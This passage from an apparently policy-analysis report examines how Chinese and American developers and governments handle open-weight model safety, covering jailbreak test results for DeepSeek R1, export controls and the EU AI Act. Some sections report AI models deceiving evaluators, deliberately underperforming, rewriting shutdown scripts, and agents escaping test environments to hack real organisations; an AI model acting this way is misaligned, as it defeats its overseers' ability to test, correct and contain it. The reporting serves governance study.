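The report has no American comparison for this finding because the institutes switched off the American closed models' safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what those models could do. That was a sensible way to compare capabilities, and if anything it made Kimi K3 look less dangerous than the American models. But readers can't tell from this assessment how often the American safeguards would have failed under the same requests.

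### What Moonshot did next

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, four days after the assessment, with a 47-page technical report. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes licence conditions that are commercial and would not hinder a hacker. A company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models has to negotiate with Moonshot, and very large products have to display the name "Kimi K3".

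Four days was little time to retrain a model, but Moonshot could have postponed the release. It could also cite the assessment as a reason to go ahead, because the institutes had found Kimi K3 well behind models already on sale. Those models were closed, however, and Kimi K3 was now the best at hacking among models that anyone could download, which a warning can end up advertising.

Moonshot also had reason to doubt the motives behind the report. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an AI incident database entry dated the day before the assessment, records that the American government had accused the company of covertly copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Washington was soon considering restrictions on Chinese models as well. A company in that position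 might expect to gain nothing from Washington by delaying.

Concordia AI reported on 29 October that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi, a change that addressed the criticism. It is not clear what the curbs consist of, what reason Moonshot gave, or whether the July assessment contributed to them. In the three months after the assessment, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, China's AI regulator issued warnings about other severe risks, and Chinese and American officials prepared for talks on AI. Any of these could have prompted Moonshot to act.

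The curbs could matter a good deal for people who use Moonshot's own service, but they can't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people downloaded in July.

Z.ai similarly announced its precautions for GLM-5.3 five weeks after CAISI's critical assessment of GLM-5.2. In both cases, a company took a step against hacking misuse within about three months of an American government report on that problem. This fits the idea that criticism of one model affects the next. But both companies' models were also rapidly getting better at hacking, which would have given the companies a reason to act without any report.

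### CAISI on DeepSeek

CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models before it tested Moonshot's. In September 2025 it reported that an updated version of R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the study. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance in AI and warned against relying on foreign models.

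Chinese readers can object, with some justification, that CAISI's reports serve American interests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. CAISI's reports rank models by country as well as by ability. CAISI introduced its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 by calling it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but said it still lagged behind the American leaders. An institute interested only in safety would have less reason to put the national comparison first.

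None of this makes the measurements wrong. A biased tester can choose which models to test and which results to emphasise, but anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the test. DeepSeek had already published a very similar result.

There is little sign that CAISI's report changed DeepSeek's behaviour. DeepSeek released V3.2 about two months later, apparently without testing its safety. DeepSeek's next models improved in some respects, but the evaluation that documents this came from Concordia AI, more than a year after CAISI's criticism.

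### DeepSeek and the journal referees

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical paper that had not been peer reviewed. On 17 September, *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers had asked for changes, and the journal could have rejected the paper. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

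DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety in response to the referees' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It is unclear from the article whether the referees asked for the whole safety report or only for clarifications. DeepSeek states in the paper's supplement that it recorded many of the benchmark scores in April 2025, three months after releasing the model, which suggests that it did at least part of the work for the journal.

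DeepSeek had worked on safety before the review. Guo and colleagues describe training R1 with 106,000 prompts and answers that DeepSeek had labelled safe or unsafe. So the review probably changed what DeepSeek measured and published more than how it built R1.

DeepSeek's safety report describes its tests in detail. The company wrote 20 test questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of harmful content and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers. It tested its own models with and without a "risk control system", which checks each user's request against a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model for review and withdraws answers that break the rules.

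| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreak | Refusals under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
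| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Without the risk control system, R1 was the least safe model in the comparison by a wide margin. People had downloaded it in that form 10.9 million times by September, according to Scientific American. Eight months after the release, DeepSeek recommended that anyone running the model add a similar system, and it published the full instructions for its own so that others could copy them.

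The tests covered content that a chatbot shouldn't produce, including discrimination, pornography, gambling and advice on crime. They did not measure how much R1 would help a novice build a biological weapon. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning could make a plan for building explosives more workable, and that retraining could remove the model's safeguards. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a critical commentary that still lists "limited safety evaluations" among the paper's failings.

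Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed DeepSeek's R1 paper, called its peer review "a very welcome precedent". Zhu Xiaohu, an AI safety researcher in Shanghai, predicted in *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025) that the paper would become a template for the industry, as R1 itself had. DeepSeek did not follow that template in its later releases, including V4.

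### Scientific peers and rival governments

DeepSeek's R1 allows an unusually close comparison of critics. In September 2025, the *Nature* paper and the CAISI report described the model's weakness to jailbreaking within two weeks of each other. DeepSeek found that R1 gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of jailbroken questions, and CAISI found that the updated version complied with 94 percent. The tests differed, so the figures don't show that the update made the model worse. DeepSeek admitted the problem in the paper and offered a remedy, but it made no comparable response to CAISI.

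The referees had more leverage over DeepSeek than CAISI did, so the difference in its responses does not show that developers listen to scientists and ignore rival governments. DeepSeek wanted a paper in *Nature* and could only get one by satisfying the referees. They made their criticisms before publication, so DeepSeek could answer them and then take credit for its openness. CAISI had no similar reward to offer, and DeepSeek could hardly have expected praise from the American government for fixing the problem.

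Critics without leverage over DeepSeek, including non-governmental ones, have had little visible effect on it. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. It was most open with critics it had chosen to work with, namely the journal's referees and later Concordia AI. A company that invites criticism has already decided to accept some embarrassment, so DeepSeek's disclosures may owe more to that decision than to the criticism.

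Moonshot's case supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Moonshot might have taken the findings about Kimi K3 more seriously if a Chinese laboratory had published them on the same day, or it might still have kept to its schedule. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI could separate the effect of the critic's nationality from the effect of the criticism by running the same kind of test before a Chinese developer's next release.

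Peer review is too slow to influence a release on its own. *Nature* published the R1 paper eight months after people began downloading the model. Government testers reported on Kimi K3 seven days after the hosted version appeared, but that still left Moonshot only four days to respond. A developer that wanted to use outside criticism would need to wait longer between launching the hosted version and releasing the weights, and say beforehand which findings would delay the release.

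## Do governments at home impose the norms?

The Chinese and American governments both affect how developers release models, but neither requires models to pass a test for dangerous capabilities before release. China requires public AI services to undergo a security assessment, which mostly covers the content of their answers. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. US federal officials have intervened in individual releases, and in June 2026 they made Anthropic withdraw two models.

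### What Chinese developers must do before release

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in 2023. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment. It must show that the model upholds core socialist values, doesn't discriminate, treats people and competitors fairly, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

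A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654, turns these aims into 31 specific risks and sets numerical pass marks. An earlier version, which the standards committee TC260 published in 2024, shows how the pass marks work. The developer prepares one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Western safety frameworks are rarely so exact. But the 31 risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network.

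The measures also apply to services, not to models themselves. In a 2025 article in *Science*, summarised by AI Safety in China, Chinese legal and industry experts, including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that the country's AI rules exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. By their account, Z.ai needs clearance to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public but not to upload the same model's weights to Hugging Face. The rules are therefore stricter for hosted services, which a developer can correct or shut down, than for weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

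The purpose of the rules helps explain this gap. China's binding AI rules have been mainly intended to control politically sensitive content, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Webster argues that open weights hardly threaten that control, because the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A government worried mainly about dissent can therefore tolerate open weights that it would want to test if its main worry were weapons.

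Newer rules have not closed the gap. AI Safety in China reports that the October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law included a promise of better monitoring of AI risks but no new duties for developers. Under a TC260 standard from September 2025, companies should prepare for AI emergencies and report serious ones to regulators. Its examples include large-scale misinformation and data leaks, but it doesn't cover loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), these require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. That duty mostly applies to systems already in use.

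### Three versions of a safety framework

Chinese officials address the more severe dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, but companies have reason to read it closely. Four months after the first version, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards to carry it out, and Sheehan and Singer note that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, soon took effect. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, describes the latest version as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

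TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covered both weapons misuse and loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists access to nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge among the risks in that version. TC260 also wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with people for control. The framework came out a year before California passed its law on catastrophic AI risks, so the Chinese drafters can't have taken the idea from American legislation. They may well have taken it from the international discussion that followed the Bletchley summit.

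Version 2.0, from September 2025, was more detailed. TC260 warned that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems that retrieve documents, and recommended excluding sensitive material on weapons from training data. To guard against loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers that could stop a system in an extreme situation.

Open weights also became a serious subject in this version, which Sheehan and Singer say contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. TC260 warned that flaws in an open model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models of their own. Its only countermeasure was better assessment of how flaws spread, which addresses the first risk but not the second.

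TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) explains more frankly why open weights are hard to control. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. Bengio and colleagues gave the same reasons in the *International AI Safety Report*. TC260 also criticizes closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards.

The treatment of loss of control changed more. Earlier versions presented it mainly as a future scenario, but version 3.0 lists behaviour that developers and testers have already seen, such as models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 names no company, but the last example fits the July break-in at Hugging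 Face by OpenAI's agents. The Chinese text therefore draws on foreign experience, mainly as evidence of what can go wrong.

The framework also has distinctly Chinese priorities. It calls innovation and development the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to the AI supply chain.

None of this obliges a developer to delay a release, though officials have described how that might change. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies outlined three layers of testing: companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, from a technical centre under the CAC, said in the same report, three years after the filing rules took effect, that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety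 guardrails.

### Proposals for tiered control

Several Chinese scholars want the rules for publishing weights to depend on how dangerous a model is. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May 2026, at a roundtable held by a court under the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic models would only have to file with the regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally be barred from publishing core technology that affects national security.

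The middle tier would resemble Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, except that outside assessors would decide when the delay ended. If they had found that the safeguards failed against simple attacks, Z.ai would have had to fix them or withhold the weights.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a negative list that would bar developers from publishing weights that help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Almost any strong coding model can find some vulnerabilities, so a literal reading of the second condition would stop most of China's leading developers from publishing their best models. A workable version would need a threshold, such as the ability to complete a whole attack without help, and a reliable test for it.

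A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang an argument against such controls. The engineer said that few people have the computing power to run these models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has that power, already has better models. This may be true of threats to the Chinese state, but a criminal needs far less computing power to attack a hospital, and smaller versions of the models take less to run.

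The Chinese government hasn't adopted any of these schemes. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for stronger safeguards against loss of control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. Webster points out that officials could respond to a new danger in other ways, such as requiring developers to filter training data. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an expert says AI safety has risen on Beijing's agenda but the government hasn't decided what it thinks.

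### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the details. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code, and of core technology from models trained on China's most sensitive data. It would restrict the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

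- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. It would mainly affect companies that sell or license unpublished technology abroad, come under foreign control, or install an unpublished model on foreign servers. The table shows how the draft would apply to four models, according to Rong.

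| Model | Condition it meets | Weights published? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Top-ten ranking | Yes | Exempt |
| Baidu, Ernie 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

The exemption would encourage companies to publish their weights to avoid the paperwork, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator would want for a dangerous model. Baidu would need permission to install Ernie 5.0 in a data centre in Singapore, while anyone there can already download Kimi K3.

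The draft's effect on the next open release is less clear. A new model isn't public until its developer uploads the weights, so the first upload might count as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that some form of approval could apply. If so, officials would be able to review every major open release in advance without passing a safety law. They might use this power lightly. AI Safety in China wrote in October that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

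The size threshold is a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3, which CAISI considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model, has 753 billion weights, well under half the limit. It would qualify only by its ranking or training compute. The draft also restricts technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which is closer to the hazard. It is unclear whether that restriction would cover a general model that is good at the task.

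The commerce ministry says the export controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) emphasise stopping the outflow of core technology. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus became independent again in August.

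The exemption for public technology helps distinguish these motives. A government concerned mainly about misuse would restrict published weights first, because criminals can get them most easily. The draft is roughly what a government would write to keep valuable companies and trade secrets at home, since published weights are no longer secret. The ban on malicious-code technology fits a concern about misuse, but I think the Manus case explains more of the draft than fear of dangerous models does.

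### Safety frameworks as emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose a way to make safety frameworks compulsory in China without presenting them as a foreign idea. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of a disaster into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety frameworks fit into the first two phases.

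During prevention, a developer would announce a framework covering which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do at each threshold. During monitoring, it would run those tests at set intervals and treat a bad result as an early warning. Regulators would require both the framework and the tests for catastrophic risks.

Under such a rule, Z.ai would have had to decide before training GLM-5.3 what level of hacking ability would delay its release. When the model's score for turning flaws into attacks then more than doubled in two months, officials could have checked whether Z.ai did what it had promised. The early phases matter most for open-weight models, because a developer can't suspend copies on other people's computers once an emergency begins.

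The proposal is localization in Acharya's sense, and it keeps the conditional promise that the AIIA commitments omit. It also builds on Xi's statement to the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. But emergency planners usually know which warning signs to watch for. A river authority, for example, has decades of records linking water levels to floods. Nobody has comparable evidence linking a benchmark score to a catastrophe, so regulators would have to accept the thresholds that companies chose or set their own with little data.

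### California's framework law

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what precautions they take when a model crosses a threshold. The risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. A company has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but allows 72 hours.

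Neither state approves models before release. Each company chooses its own thresholds and is then legally bound by them. Suppose one developer writes that it will withhold any model that reaches a certain level of biological capability, while another writes that it "may consider" doing so. If both release such a model, only the first has clearly broken the law. SB 53 therefore makes existing promises more credible but gives companies a reason to make weaker ones. Much depends on how California enforces it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the United States.

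The law can get developers to publish safety frameworks even if they don't adopt the practices behind them. For example, xAI updated its framework as legal deadlines approached, but the AI Safety Index reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

California's legislators clearly borrowed from developers, since they required a practice that companies had begun voluntarily in 2023. Twelve companies had frameworks before the law took effect, so regulation can't explain how the norm began, though some later adopters may have expected the law.

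### Washington's interventions in 2026

Federal policy has been much harder to predict. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order from June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's title calls this a "de facto" licensing system.

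A request from officials who can also use export controls is hard to refuse, so OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that the company thought a limited release was right. DiMaggio and Powell saw something similar at the television station WNET, which conformed without an order because it depended on federal money.

These interventions changed releases, but they probably did not spread a norm. A norm has to be specific enough for people to recognise a violation. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the government would not disclose how its framework worked. Other developers could see that officials might object to a powerful model, but they couldn't learn which test results would cause an objection or which safeguards would resolve it.

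The government could make Anthropic withdraw its models only because Anthropic had not published their weights. Cheung and Wang point out that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights once a developer has published them. American pressure therefore falls mainly on closed models. Chinese pressure also does under the filing rules, and would under the draft export controls.

### Do governments borrow from one another?

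The order of events rules out some borrowing. China's filing rules took effect in August 2023, a month before any company published a safety framework, so they can't have been copied from that practice. The Chinese proposals for tiered control were already under discussion in May 2026, before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

The training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in China's draft export controls is better evidence of borrowing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least that many calculations, but exempted published weights. China's draft has a similar exemption, but this is weak evidence because many countries' export controls exempt public information. The shared threshold is stronger evidence because nothing about the technology makes 10²⁶ the obvious choice,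 and European law uses a figure ten times lower. According to Rong, China's commerce ministry said it had referred to common international practice. The Trump administration rescinded the American rule two days before it was due to take effect, so China may have copied part of a policy that the United States had already abandoned.

Chinese experts also study foreign developers. The CAICT report that rated 15 coding models referred to risk assessment frameworks from the European Union, Britain and leading AI companies. Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks. Full independence is unlikely, given the CAICT report's references to foreign frameworks and Zhang and colleagues' own proposal to adapt a practice that began in American companies.

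Webster credits Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos with changing how the US government assessed AI risks. Anthropic voluntarily restricted the model in April, and two months later the government was imposing restrictions on the company. Officials apparently accepted Anthropic's warning about the danger but did not accept that the company should decide how to respond.

Rising capabilities could have produced some of these changes without any borrowing. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, says Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged behind American ones, and paid more attention as they approached the frontier. Rising capabilities don't explain the shared threshold, but they explain the timing of China's interest better than foreign examples do, because those examples had been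 available for years.

Governments seem to adopt one another's technical definitions and policy tools more readily than one another's aims. China used an American threshold to protect its own technology, and its older rules still serve mainly to control content.

### Do Chinese companies wait for the state?

The AI Safety Index reviewers thought that the Chinese companies' ratings reflected China's rules more than the companies' own efforts, and much of the evidence supports this view. Chinese developers test for the content risks that the filing rules cover, but no large Chinese developer has clearly published a safety framework, and no Chinese rule requires one.

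Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the main evidence against the view that governments at home impose the norms, because no public rule or order required it. But by early July 2026, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. Z.ai announced its delay about five weeks later.

The meetings probably didn't cause the delay. Officials at them raised the idea of treating the leakage or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, and a two-week wait followed by worldwide publication would do little to prevent leakage. Alibaba also attended, and by mid-August it had gone back to publishing the weights of its top models. If the ministry pressed both companies to hold back, Alibaba ignored it almost completely. Z.ai may still have expected regulation and wanted to look responsible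 before it arrived, which would count as regulation in the broad sense even without an order.

DeepSeek's behaviour suggests that testing models and publishing the results should be considered separately. Zhang and colleagues write that the company has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. It later paid Concordia AI for an evaluation that no rule required. At least one company therefore looks for dangerous capabilities without waiting for the state, though it has been slower to make public promises about what it would do if it found them.

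A Chinese company has sensible reasons to wait before making such promises. Regulators might later choose different thresholds, or turn the company's own threshold into a rule that binds it more tightly than its competitors. Making frameworks compulsory, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would remove the second worry, since every large developer would have to publish one. It would also show which companies had been testing in private. Those that had could set detailed thresholds within weeks, while the rest would have to copy someone else's or start testing.

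## Does access to foreign markets spread the norms?

European law has prompted several Chinese developers to publish summaries of their training data. None of them is known to have published a safety framework or dangerous-capability tests in order to do business in Europe. Many companies in the United States use Chinese models, but they choose them mostly for price, performance and control over their own data. Some American politicians want to bar Chinese models from government work however safe they are, which would leave the developers with little to gain from safety testing.

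### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect in the 1990s after the state's rules on car exhaust. California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, carmakers met them because the Californian market was too big to lose, and other states later adopted the same limits. The effect requires a large, rich market with strict rules, and outside producers that depend on selling there. Vogel also argued that a company that has already paid to meet a strict rule gains if its own government imposes the rule on competitors that haven't, so exporters may start lobbying for regulation at home.

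Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made a similar argument about the European Union in 2012 and called it the Brussels effect. She gives five conditions for the effect, and publishing a model's weights changes most of them.

| Condition | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The market is too valuable to leave | The developer would lose all its European sales | The developer would lose only the sales and fees it collects itself |
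| The regulator can enforce its rules | It can make the developer change or withdraw the service | It can fine the developer or act against hosting companies, but copies remain |
| The rules are strict | The full rules apply | Lighter rules apply, except to the most advanced models |
| The people the rules protect can't easily leave | Europeans buy in Europe, where the rules apply | Europeans can download the weights from a site anywhere |
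| Making a separate version for one market isn't worthwhile | The developer can add filters for European customers only | Everyone usually downloads the same weights |

The last condition favours regulators. If a European rule persuaded Moonshot to remove hazardous biology from its training data, users in Brazil and India would download the same safer model. Open weights make it harder to force a developer to comply, but if it does comply, users outside the regulator's jurisdiction also benefit.

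A calculation shows why the first condition matters. Suppose access to a market is worth V to a developer, compliance costs C, and complying raises its chance of access from q to p. The developer gains by complying only if (p − q) × V is greater than C. To use invented numbers, suppose a closed developer earns $50 million a year in Europe and can raise its chance of access from 10 to 90 percent by spending $10 million. Complying is worth $40 million, so it complies. If the developer publishes its weights and earns only $5 million directly from Europeans, because the rest run the model elsewhere, complying is worth $4 million and it doesn't comply. A large fine could reverse the second result if the regulator could collect it.

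Moonshot and Alibaba are beginning to raise V by charging outside hosting companies. A developer that earns money from European hosts has more to lose if a regulator tells those hosts to stop hosting its models.

### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. The law therefore still covers companies that publish weights for free, though doing so makes it harder to enforce. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, some duties apply to all developers, and extra ones apply to developers of the most advanced models.

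All developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Most must also give technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

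Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. European lawmakers treated openness as a public benefit that justified lighter duties for ordinary models, but not for the most dangerous ones, where being able to recall a model matters most.

A developer can instead try to exclude Europe. Tencent's 2024 licence for its Hunyuan-Large model did not cover the European Union, although a licence alone can't prevent people there from downloading the model.

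The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a standard way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, reports to the Commission's AI Office on each model, and releases a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This condition on release is similar to the one in the Seoul commitments.

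Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, although the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Because companies have these incentives to sign, a signature is weak evidence that they believe in the norm.

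| Developer | Position on the Code in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters, as did 14 smaller or more specialised companies |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Declined to sign |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Z.ai | Not on the Commission's list |
| MiniMax | Not on the list, but describes itself as a signatory |

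MiniMax ticked "Yes" when a Commission form asked whether it had signed. The Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, so MiniMax may have signed recently. Or it may have misread the question, which is in a section about copyright.

### What Chinese developers have published

The best evidence of a Brussels effect on Chinese developers concerns training summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, searches for and grades them. Five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed eight summaries from four Chinese developers: MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

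Enforcement probably explains part of this increase, but AIAL says the documents are very hard to find, so it may have missed some in August. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai don't appear on the tracker. Their absence is hard to interpret because the tracker's list of 46 models without a summary includes no Chinese models, which suggests AIAL hasn't checked them.

The Chinese summaries are about as good as the American ones. AIAL gave transparency grades of C+ to MiniMax's M3, Tencent's Hy3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and C to ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. DeepSeek V4 got a D+. In August, AIAL accused most developers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". For example, none had named the specific websites it collected data from, although the official form asks for them.

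MiniMax also says on its *Terms & Policy* page that it published its summary under the AI Act "to support customers who intend to deploy our models" in the EU. This is the clearest statement of market access as a motive from any Chinese developer. The timing is consistent with that motive. According to MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the model went on the European market on 1 June and the company last updated the summary on 22 July, 11 days before enforcement began. The Commission's form requires developers to complete it before a model goes on sale, so MiniMax seems to have responded more to the threat of enforcement than to the rule.

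MiniMax's training summary covers where the data came from, how the company respects copyright, and how it removes illegal material. It doesn't cover whether M3 can help someone attack a network or make a pathogen, because the form for these summaries doesn't require safety information. A developer can fill in the form in a few days, while testing for biological risks requires specialists and may produce an embarrassing result.

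Access to the European market has led some Chinese developers to adopt a disclosure rule, but there is no sign yet that it has led any of them to run dangerous-capability evaluations. A Chinese developer could have sent the AI Office a safety report privately, since the Code doesn't require signatories to publish everything they submit, but none has publicly said it did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

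The Commission's best-known inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that signed the Code. In October it asked them for information about the incidents in which their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

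The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the exemption applies, the Commission can regulate the models a company sells but has much less control over how carefully the company tests them beforehand.

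An investigation could also discourage other developers from disclosing accidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the breaches themselves. A Chinese developer that has signed nothing and reported no accidents might conclude that staying quiet is safer, unless the Commission also pursues companies that do so. The AI Office could pursue them through their training summaries, since AIAL says the Office is already checking whether developers have published these. An inquiry into a missing summary for Kimi K3 would show whether the Commission can make a developer of open-weight models comply.

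### What foreign buyers ask for

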